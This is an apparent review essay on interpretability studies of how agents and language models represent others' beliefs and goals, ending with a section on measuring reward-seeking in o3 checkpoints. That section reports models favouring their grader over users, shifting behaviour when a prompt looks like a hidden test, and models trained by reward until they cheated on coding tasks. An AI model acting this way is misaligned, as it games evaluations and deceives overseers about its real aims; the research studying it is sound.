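Matiisen and colleagues also paired each agent from the first scheme with two unfamiliar partners that went straight to fixed landmarks, so the agent only had to take the remaining one. For each agent in the training run described above, the table below shows how often it took each landmark when its usual team covered all three, and how often the new team covered all three when that landmark was the only one free.

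| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: choices in its usual team | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| First agent: success with fixed partners | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Second agent: choices in its usual team | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Second agent: success with fixed partners | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Third agent: choices in its usual team | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Third agent: success with fixed partners | 5% | 2% | 78% |

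Success fell to 2–5% when the free landmark was one the agent had almost never taken, even though the fixed partners should have been easy to predict. High success at a favourite landmark is no evidence that the agent was reading its partners' goals, since it would probably have gone there anyway.

An agent could represent its partners' goals correctly and still fail this test because its own habit was too strong or the situation was too unfamiliar. The third agent, for example, had almost never seen another agent settle on landmark 3.

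*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents can do poorly with new partners largely because they face situations they did not meet in training. In Overcooked, a video game adapted for research, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. The researchers trained ten agents, each with a copy of itself, then paired them with one another. In three of the five kitchens, the average score dropped by 61, 104 and 118 points. The researchers then trained new agents from a wider range of starting situations, collected by pairing different agents. Each new agent still trained only with a copy of itself, but the drops shrank to 8, 44 and 71 points. The remaining drops of 44 and 71 points may have other causes.

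Shuffling also helped agents work with unfamiliar partners. The shuffled agents succeeded about as often with fixed partners as with each other. Training each agent with a varied set of partners improved teamwork among the trained agents, but they still succeeded less often with fixed partners than with each other, perhaps because none of their training partners behaved like the fixed ones.

The 50–70% accuracy came from the shuffled agents, while the 2–5% success came from agents trained without shuffling, so the two results together don't show that the agents had information about their teammates' goals but failed to use it. Neither result shows whether an agent used what the probe could read. To test that, the researchers would have had to alter the information in the hidden layer, for instance by patching, and see where the agent went. For example, if its teammates were heading for landmarks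 1 and 3, the agent should have gone to landmark 2. If the agent used this information, changing the first teammate's decoded destination from landmark 1 to landmark 2 should have sent the agent to landmark 1.

### Abilities that a snapshot does not show

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) is about information that the layout does not reveal at the start. Its Overcooked agents had memory and worked with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could decide which job its partner did, so it benefited from finding out which one the partner did faster. The probes targeted the partner's speeds, which are abilities rather than goals.

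The probes did no better at the start of an episode than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent worked with its partner. This is more informative than Matiisen and colleagues' result at the first time step, because here the information had to come from what happened during the episode. The agents also tended to give a partner the job it did faster. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths, the agents changed the assignment.

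The comparison between agents complicates the claim in the title. Probe accuracy also rose, though less, in agents trained with only one partner and in agents trained with many partners but unable to assign jobs. An agent trained with one partner has no reason to learn how partners differ. A probe could still work on it because a fast partner leaves traces in the kitchen, such as fuller pots, and a network that tracks the pots will carry some information about speed. Random numbers are too weak a baseline to rule this out. A record of the agent's observations, or the memory of an untrained network, would be a better baseline.

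The researchers also trained and tested the probes on different episodes with the same partners, so the probes' accuracy does not show that they could predict a new partner's speed. The researchers did not alter the agents' memories to see whether the job assignments changed. They suggest transplanting a memory from one episode into another as future work, mainly to test whether it helps an agent adapt to the same partner more quickly.

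### Predicting other cars

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined probes with an input baseline and a test of whether a network uses the information the probes find. They studied a network trained to imitate recorded human driving, one trained by reward in a simulator, and one that predicts the movements of several vehicles. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

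Cars are in some squares far more often than others, so a probe could raise its plain accuracy just by predicting the common ones. Jeon and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions for a square that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. They averaged the score over all squares so that rare and common ones counted equally. For other vehicles, the imitation network's score stayed below 10%, compared with more than 50% for the car's own future position. The table shows how many points higher the score for other vehicles was when probes used the networks' activations rather than their raw inputs.

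| | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 80,000 training scenes | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Reward, 100 training scenes | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Reward, 10,000 training scenes | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

With more training, the reward-trained network drove much better, and its rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 9.1% to 2.3%. But it lost its advantage over the raw inputs for predicting other cars four seconds ahead. Good driving in this simulator evidently did not require other cars' more distant futures to be easy to read from the network. A high driving score is therefore poor evidence that a network predicts what other drivers will do.

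Even a successful probe would not show that these networks had inferred another vehicle's goal. The imitation and reward-trained networks received each surrounding vehicle's goal position as input, so a probe could simply recover that input. A vehicle's position one second later also depends mostly on its current speed and direction.

The intervention experiment is closer to the test that Matiisen and colleagues did not run. It followed a method for studying a single agent's plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used directions found by probes to edit a game-playing agent's internal state, so that the agent formed a worse plan and carried it out. Jeon and colleagues took a probe's weights for a chosen future position of another vehicle and added them to that vehicle's activations in an early layer. In some cases the chosen position was in the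 car's path, and in others it corrected a wrong prediction. They then used a second probe, on a later layer, to read the car's own plan.

The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the reward-trained network and 40 of 64 for the third network. The imitation network's plan switched route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have.

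These results are evidence that information about other vehicles affects later stages of the network, but the second probe measured a decoded plan, which could change without any change in the car's steering or braking. The results also don't establish how often a meaningless edit would have had the same effect. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples with randomly chosen positions, some of which left the plan unchanged while another made it zigzag, but they give no success rate. If random edits also changed the plan in about 60% of cases, the content of the prediction would not explain the effect.

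### Testing use in groups of agents

*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, early 2025) described research on the inner workings of such systems as "anecdotal" and recommended methods including patching and steering. Later experiments have intervened on interacting agents, but most did not target one agent's representation of another's goal.

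Zhang, Phi and colleagues trained one agent to visit new tiles and another to block it (*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, 2025). As the agents learned to interact, patterns of activity in their two networks became correlated. Disrupting the parts of the networks responsible for this correlation substantially reduced the agents' social actions. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), artificial agents had to coordinate their actions to earn a reward. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers disrupted units related to it, according to UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*.

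These experiments show that the agents needed the disrupted units to interact, but they don't show what the units represented. An agent would also cooperate less if it lost track of where its partner was or could no longer wait. In related experiments, the dissertation *Learning to work with others* reports that silencing units associated with waiting had a different effect from silencing units associated with starting to move, but waiting and starting to move are both the agent's own actions. Replacing the representation of one partner goal with that of another is a more specific test than silencing, because researchers can predict what the agent should do instead.

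In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) altered a network's estimates of simulated pedestrians' preferences and beliefs. The network predicts where the pedestrians will go but does not act itself. The pedestrians choose among 24 places according to their preferences and which places they believe are open. The researchers trained the network with the true preferences and beliefs, then made it predict destinations using only its estimates of these and the pedestrian's current path. When they replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for another type of activity, the predicted destinations shifted towards places suited to that activity. When they marked a place as closed in the estimated beliefs, the network became less likely to predict it, "though in a complex way".

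The estimated goal clearly affects the prediction here, but the researchers gave the network a separate place for preferences and told it the right answers during training, so the result does not show that an agent trained only by reward would develop anything similar. The estimated beliefs could also be a rule about behaviour. The network's main clue that someone thinks a place is closed is that they used to go there and have recently stopped, and the rule "people who have stopped going somewhere won't go there next" gives the same prediction. Doering and colleagues themselves point out that without true labels, nobody could distinguish inferring a mental state from learning something that merely correlates with it in behaviour.

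In a group, an intervention also affects more than the first altered action. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, removed one component of the activations of language models playing a repeated game, then let the game continue because each altered move becomes part of the history to which both players respond. Similarly, with the three landmarks, an agent that turned towards landmark 1 after an edit could cause its teammate to give up that landmark. The final arrangement would then seem to confirm a prediction that was wrong when the agent made it. An experimenter would need to record the agent's first change of direction with its teammates' movements held fixed, then let all the agents respond and see which landmarks they covered.

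## Finding and altering characters' beliefs inside language models

Researchers have replaced one represented mental state with another more often in language models than in navigation agents. They have mostly worked with the beliefs of characters in short stories. Stories suit this work because changing one sentence can change what a character believes while leaving almost everything else the same.

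### Two views of a pitcher of milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was an early attempt to find characters' beliefs inside a language model. In one of its stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers ended each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict whether the statement was true according to the character and whether it was true according to an all-knowing observer.

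They probed the attention heads of a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Many heads revealed the observer's view. Most revealed nothing about Noor's, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers identified Noor's view correctly more than 80% of the time.

The observer's view is easier to decode. The swap happens in both versions of the story, so the observer's answer is always almond milk, and a probe could recover that answer from a network that only tracked the last milk mentioned.

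Noor's view is harder to decode. Suppose the network kept one number for whether the statement was true and another for whether Noor saw the swap. Noor would agree with a true statement if she saw the swap, and with a false one if she missed it. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. An accuracy above 80% is therefore evidence that the network had already combined the two facts, although the margin is small and the researchers selected the best of many heads.

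### Steering towards a belief

Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by adding a chosen direction to the activations of the most informative heads while it answered questions about what the characters believed. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Direction added | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
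| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the observer" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction the probes used to read the character's view had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest the observer's view overpowered it. A direction that lets a probe read a belief may still be useless for changing that belief.

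The most effective direction came from a probe that learned both views at once. On a second model, DeepSeek-7B, it raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions correct only rose from 37% to 38%, while the share with exactly one correct rose from 46% to 61%. A model that gave the same answer whether or not the character saw the change would get exactly one version right. The steering may therefore mostly have pushed DeepSeek-7B towards the answer that didn't match reality.

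### Control tasks

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, using the same kind of stories. They probed the residual stream, a running record at each word that every layer adds its results to.

A probe on the largest of these models has 16,385 parameters, enough to fit coincidences in the training stories. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to address this. The researcher trains a second probe on the same activations with arbitrary labels. If it is nearly as accurate as the first, the first probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn rather than from anything the network has computed.

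Bortoletto and colleagues made their control task by shuffling the belief labels among the stories. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored at chance, and the researchers concluded that the probes trained on the original labels were not exploiting spurious correlations.

That conclusion is stronger than the control supports. No probe can predict randomly shuffled labels for stories it has not seen, so it is bound to score at chance on new stories. Hewitt and Liang's original version of the control was more demanding. They gave each word an arbitrary label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well on new sentences by memorising words. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any confound in the stories. Even if the real probe had relied on the phrase "does not see", a probe trained on shuffled labels would still have scored at chance.

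In a second, more informative control, the researchers compressed the activations to the few directions along which they varied most, which left the probes with far fewer parameters. The probes kept most of their accuracy, so their success had not depended on their size.

Even the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, gave 95% accuracy for the observer's view, which fits the suspicion that this view is easy to recover from the wording. Accuracy for the character's view rose with model size, reaching about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 but only about 60% for a Pythia model of similar size. Further training to follow instructions raised accuracy for the character's view by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models and made little difference in the largest.

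Accuracy for the character's view was also sensitive to wording. Adding ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) before the statement lowered it, as did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story did not help. Accuracy for the observer's view stayed at around 95% or higher. If the network had a general way of representing what a character believes, a few stray words should not have disturbed it.

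### A vector that raises every score

Bortoletto and colleagues also tried a simpler way of steering. They ran the model on each story followed by a desired answer and again on the story followed by an undesired one, then averaged the differences in activations:

steering vector = average of [activations(story + desired answer) − activations(story + undesired answer)].

They added a multiple of this vector at each word the model generated. The table gives the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly, before and after steering. The vectors came from the first task only.

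| | What does the character believe, given what they saw? | What will the character do, given what they saw? | What does the character believe, given what they did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47% → 91% | 38% → 54% | 31% → 87% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56% → 89% | 52% → 60% | 52% → 80% |

These gains are large and extend to tasks that did not contribute to the vector. They are smallest for predicting actions, the only one of the three tasks that requires the model to combine a belief with a desire.

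The researchers suggest that the vector represents taking another agent's perspective. But the vector is the difference between desired and undesired answers, so it could just make the model better at choosing answers that fit the story. Steering also improved scores on stories in which the event changed nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes coffee. The researchers took this as a sign that steering does no harm elsewhere, but it is also consistent with a general improvement in answering questions.

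*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* reports similar gains from steering attention heads in models that process images as well as text.

### Why a change in score is not enough

Even if steering changed only the answers about beliefs, it would not show that the model normally uses the steered direction. For example, the network of the robot watcher from the first section might have a unit that stays at zero in every ordinary episode but has a strong connection to the answer "blue". Increasing that unit's activation would make the watcher predict blue, even though the unit plays no part in its ordinary predictions.

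Comparing the result with pushes in random directions shows that the effect depends on the direction. But neither this comparison nor a probe can show whether the network normally uses that direction or only responds when pushed along it. In one model that *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes, a probe could decode the moral framing of a question, but that information had no measurable effect on the model's verdict.

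Patching is a better test because it inserts activations the network produced in another situation, and the researcher can predict exactly which answer should follow.

### Patching one pair of stories

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote pairs of stories about two people filling two containers. In the first story of a pair, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer coffee. In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another drink, so the right answer to the same question is tea.

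Patching this pair takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the second story and record its activations at the last position before the answer.
2. Run it on the first story, but at one chosen layer replace the activations at that position with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.

If the patch carries the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". But Prakash and colleagues suspected that the model's earlier layers encode only where to find the answer. In the second story, the answer is the first drink mentioned. A patch that carries the instruction "fetch the first drink" should make the model answer "beer", because beer comes first in the story it is now processing.

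| Layers patched | What the patch should carry | Predicted answer | Observed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Where to find the answer (the first drink) | Beer | Beer, consistently |
| After 56 | The answer itself | Tea | Tea, in all 80 pairs |

These results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The "beer" result is impressive because beer is the wrong answer to both stories, so a patch that merely carried over the second story's answer would not produce it. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce the same mistake every time.

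### How the model links people, containers and drinks

Prakash and colleagues explain the results with a simple program. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks of that drink's person and container, which act as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the program makes a second copy of their marks and searches for the matching address. The match gives it the mark "second drink", and another search turns that mark into the word "coffee". The researchers call each search a lookback.

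Testing such a program against a network is called causal abstraction. The researcher matches each variable in the program to a place in the network, makes the same change to both, and checks whether the program and the network give the same answer. The usual score is the percentage of cases where their answers match.

To test the stored addresses, the researchers made a pair of stories that differed only in the order of the two sentences. They patched the activations at the words for the drinks. If those activations carried the addresses, the patch should have made the model answer Carla's question with the wrong drink, and it usually did between layers 33 and 38.

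They report evidence for the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose all three models in the study because each answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, and they patched only stories that the models got right. The study therefore provides little evidence about how these models fail or what weaker models do.

Two features of the setup limit what we can conclude about attribution from the mechanism. First, the prompt told the model that characters form beliefs only from what they do or can observe, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown", so the model did not have to supply those rules itself. Second, no character in these stories has a false belief. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea, so the stories test for knowledge and ignorance, like most of the chimpanzee experiments. However, the researchers report that the mechanism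 generalises to stories that include false beliefs, like the one about Noor.

### When one character can see another

Other stories also specified whether Bob could observe Carla's actions. If he could, the model should say that he believes the cup contains coffee, and if not, it should answer "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues recorded a model's activations on a story in which Bob could see Carla, then patched them in as the model processed a story in which he could not. Patching at the sentence about who could see whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Patching at the question and answer positions worked only after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither patch worked alone.

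Another lookback would explain the gap. On this account, the sentence about seeing creates a mark, and one copy stays there while another moves on to the question. The model has to match the two copies to fetch the information, so replacing only one would produce a mismatch. The researchers therefore predicted that replacing both would work even in the gap, and it did, from layer 10 onwards.

This is good evidence that the model connects Bob's answer to what the text says he could see. It is less clear what information the model retrieves. The researchers think it is the mark of the character being watched, but with only two characters they could not distinguish this from other possibilities.

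### Belief and reality in the same story

A system that links Carla, a cup and coffee could use the link equally well to answer a question about what Carla did or what she believes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the point at which a model separates beliefs from facts. A typical story was "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by a question about Anna's belief or the cup's real colour.

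They patched only a few directions at the colour word, rather than whole sets of activations. An automated search chose these directions to change the answer about Anna's belief when copied from another story. Copying the same directions changed the answer about reality almost as well, recovering about 87% to 95% of the effect in three models. The directions seemed to encode a colour but not whether it was real or believed.

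A probe at the same word still identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. The information was available there, but the patched directions did not carry it. A researcher who used only the probe might have concluded that the model separates belief from reality at that word.

The separation appeared later, at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took directions from a text in which someone held a belief about a different object in a different colour, and copied them into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The answer switched to the colour that Anna believed in every case. The patch had evidently changed which of the story's two colours the model selected, without bringing in the colour from the other text.

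They also removed these directions from ordinary runs, with nothing copied in. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Removal comes closer than steering to testing whether the model normally uses these directions, because it doesn't push the model towards a particular answer.

### An outdated photograph

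Psychologists have long used a control for false-belief stories in which a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. A person has to keep the pictured scene separate from the real one, just as they keep Sally's belief separate from where the marble is, but a photograph has no mind. If a mechanism is specific to minds, it should matter for the belief and not for the photograph.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, applied this control to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation differed from the current state of the world, and these heads affected the answers whether the representation was an agent's belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the word for the answer.

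Sahin concludes that the model may be reusing a general mechanism for detecting when a representation and reality differ. Sahin also counts the results as evidence against memorisation, because the stories varied the belief, the real situation and the right answer separately. These results come from one model, so they need to be repeated in others.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by Steele, Wen and Han, supports the same conclusion. In three other small models, directions that selected between reality and one alternative, such as a painting, also worked for beliefs, films, the past and hypothetical situations, and belief did not stand out from the rest.

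The photograph control leaves out both error and goal-directed action. A photograph is outdated but not mistaken, because it correctly shows the scene when it was taken, and it has no goals to act on. To predict where Sally will look, a model has to combine the outdated location with what she wants, so a mechanism it also uses for photographs cannot be the whole of attribution. That mechanism could be the part that keeps the old location available.

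### Units that respond more to beliefs than to photographs

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, average scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68, although general ability could explain much of that.

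They then borrowed a method from brain imaging. In 20 models, they compared each unit's activity while the model read stories that required theory of mind and control stories that did not. One set paired false-belief stories with stories about outdated things such as photographs and timetables. They selected the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total, and set their activity to zero to see which abilities got worse.

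Removing the selected units lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics, as one would expect if the two share mechanisms. But performance also fell when the researchers removed the same number of units whose activity barely differed between the stories. On the scale of their statistical model, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than removing the comparison units. It lowered pragmatics performance by 0.30, only 0.07 more than the comparison. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from removing units at all, regardless of which ones.

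The selected units were not specific to social reasoning either. Removing them had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are and what state they are in, which doesn't require reasoning about minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the two social abilities may both rely on this more general one.

Their results do not contradict Sahin's. They compared beliefs with photographs to find units that respond differently to the two, while Sahin found heads that matter for both. A model could easily have both kinds of component.

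### Does attribution need dedicated machinery?

There is only weak evidence that language models have machinery dedicated to theory of mind, which researchers could look for in a new model as evidence of the ability. *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which theory of mind depended on very few of a model's connections, but those connections were closely tied to how the model handles word order and context. A small set of connections may matter to theory of mind because many abilities depend on it.

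The same question is open for people. Neuroscientists have identified a theory-of-mind network by looking for brain regions that are more active during false-belief stories than during stories about misleading pictures. According to Tsvilodub and colleagues, economic games and stories about moral intentions also activate the network. It is therefore less likely to respond only to some quirk of false-belief stories, but all these tasks share features other than mental states. Heyes raises the same difficulty about behavioural evidence, arguing that attention could explain some apparent mindreading.

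Finding that a language model uses general machinery to track a character's belief is no evidence against the model attributing that belief. If people turned out to understand Sally with the same machinery they use for photographs, that would not show that they don't attribute a belief to her. The test is whether the model ties the outdated information to the right character and uses it, together with that character's goal, to predict what the character will do. General machinery could do this, but it could also implement Perner's rule that people search where they last saw a thing, without representing anyone's goal.

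None of these studies patched a character's goal. To test goals directly, researchers could write two stories in which Noor has the same belief but wants different things, copy the activations that represent her desire from one story to the other, and see what the model then predicts she will do. Bortoletto and colleagues note that their methods could be adapted to desires and intentions.

### How patching can mislead

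Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying activations along only some directions can activate what they call a dormant pathway, one that the network does not use in ordinary runs. Copying all the activations does not carry this risk.

Suppose two numbers describe part of a layer. The first is 1 when Carla believes the cup holds tea and −1 when she believes it holds coffee, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in ordinary stories, but a positive value would make the model answer "tea". The network therefore uses neither number to answer questions about Carla.

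Suppose a researcher copies a single direction, an equal mixture of the two numbers, from a tea story into a coffee story. The tea state is (1, 0) and the coffee state is (−1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0). The part of that difference along the mixed direction is (1, 1). Adding it to the coffee state gives (0, 1), and the model answers "tea". This makes the direction look like the model's representation of Carla's belief, even though copying both numbers would have given (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

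Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a model choosing between two names to complete a sentence. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. An automated search is especially likely to find such directions because it selects whatever changes the answer most.

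Checking whether the edit is unusually large would not reveal the problem, because in the example the edit (1, 1) is shorter than the natural difference (2, 0). Removing the direction from an ordinary run does not always reveal it either. In the example, removal would turn the coffee state (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), which makes the second number positive and changes the answer to "tea". The removal test that Steele and colleagues used therefore makes an illusion less likely but does not rule one out.

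*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defended patching, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. This is fair if the aim is to find ways of controlling a model, since patching does change the model's answer. It is less helpful for someone who wants to know how the model produces its answers when nobody interferes.

Prakash and colleagues have stronger evidence here because they got the "beer" result both by copying selected directions and by copying the entire residual stream at that position. The model had produced that entire residual stream itself while processing another story.

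### Several explanations for one network

Another weakness of causal abstraction is that a complicated enough mapping between the program and the network could calculate Carla's belief from the words of the story by itself, as an overly powerful probe could. In 2025 Denis Sutter and others argued that any network can be made to fit any program if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. Steele and colleagues summarise this result and respond by allowing only simple linear mappings.

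Even with simple mappings, one set of results can fit more than one program. In the stories about Bob and Carla, the mark for beer could mean "first drink" or "second drink from the end", which are the same drink when a story has only two. A researcher could test which it means by copying the mark from a story with two drinks into a story with three. The model should name the first drink if the mark means "first" and the middle drink if it means "second from the end".

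A more important ambiguity is between belief and action. Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, and coffee is also what she put in it. A program that tracks who poured what would predict the same answers as one that tracks who believes what, including the surprising answer "beer". The false-belief version of the story about Noor has the same ambiguity, because she still believes that the pitcher contains the oat milk she poured. A story in which Carla fills the cup from a jug labelled "coffee" that really holds tea would help separate the two explanations. Patching the mark for her drink into another such story should produce the drink named on the label if the model tracks her belief, and the drink she poured if it tracks her action.

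## Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Unlike the characters in a story a model reads, the model's grader has power over it. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs during training or testing. A model that works out what its grader rewards can score well on almost any task. A model that tries to do what its developers want can also score well, as long as the grader rewards that. The two kinds of model behave differently only when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

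In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research created such conflicts by changing what models believed. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A high score alone does not make a model reward-seeking, because a model can earn one through reinforced habits without representing a grader.

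### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers had a language model write thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents set in a fictional world where the grader rewards one style of code and a rival party prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model to predict the text of these documents, as models do in their original training. They trained a second copy the same way on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy's training set had about 4,600 documents on each party, matched for total length. Both then did the same coding tasks.

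The styles were deliberately trivial. The choices were between building a list in a single expression (a list comprehension) and building it step by step in a loop, between single and double quotation marks, and between two ways of handling errors. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has little reason to change its habits except to suit someone.

The documents describe what each party rewards or prefers but never show a model acting on that information. If they had, the trained model could have copied the behavior it read about, and its new style would not have been evidence that it was trying to please anyone.

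As in the goggles test, the two groups differ only in their earlier experience, but here that experience concerns what another party wants rather than what it can see.

### Why the prompt would not do

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have taken much less effort, but a model might not have believed them there. The claims were false and often implausible, such as that OpenAI's executives insist on loops. The model might also have recognised the conflict as a test and done whatever it thought the testers wanted.

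The researchers tried prompts anyway, on an early and a late checkpoint (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3. When the prompt also told the model to please one party above all, its style followed that party, which showed that the method could detect a known preference. Without that instruction, both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but neither did so consistently more than the other. The results also depended on details of the prompt. In one arrangement, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. When the researchers added one line that looked like a label for a hidden test, GPT-5.5 instead favoured users over the grader by 5 points and OpenAI's leadership over the grader by 9.

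This instability is a good reason to distrust the prompts. Højmark and colleagues also distrust them because they did not show the late checkpoint to be more reward-seeking, a result the researchers had expected and later found with document training. That is a weaker argument, because the experiments were partly meant to find out whether reward-seeking grows during training.

### When one party's wishes suggest another's

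In the first version of the document training, each model read about only one party's preference. The researchers tested this version on models they had trained to please a particular party, and the models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote list comprehensions.

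The researchers call this belief transfer. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model that cares only about its users could sensibly guess that graders reward what users like. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they mention another possibility, that the model simply thinks of comprehensions because it has read so much about them.

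Giving the rival party the opposite preference addresses both problems. If the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, a model that serves its users should write loops. The text given to each copy also describes both styles, so familiarity alone shouldn't favour either style.

The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which was represented by an invented Digital Code Clarity Act. They expected the law to matter least to a model writing code, which made it a useful baseline. They also set these three against one another, because if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, the gaps between, for instance, users and EU law should tend to grow too.

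The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, with 36 trained copies of each, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's advantage over all three rivals grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps between the rivals changed much less. The growth was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some other tasks, and on one set the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. All four checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

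### Models with a known preference

A method that always pointed to the grader would have produced much the same result at any single checkpoint. To check for this, the researchers used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait, as positive controls. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

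To make each organism, they put the model in a workspace where the three parties' wishes conflicted and told it to act for one of them. They kept only the attempts in which it did so, removed any mention of the instruction from its reasoning, and trained a fresh copy of the model on these edited attempts. Before any document training, the organisms named the intended party 82% to 99% of the time when asked whom they served, and acted for that party in about 70% of new conflicts.

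On short programming problems, the document method identified the right party for all three organisms. The grader organism, for example, used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users did not than when the preferences were reversed.

On three of the four sets of tasks, the organism trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism, which had learned its preference least reliably of the organisms and came from a model that already favoured the grader. Training did move the gap towards users on all four sets. Their explanation is plausible, but someone who did not know how the organism had been trained would have concluded from those three sets that it cared more about the grader. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing a model before and after training than for determining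 whom a single model serves.

Another comparison used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained with rewards on coding tasks until they learned to cheat for high scores. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the more strongly reward-seeking of the two.

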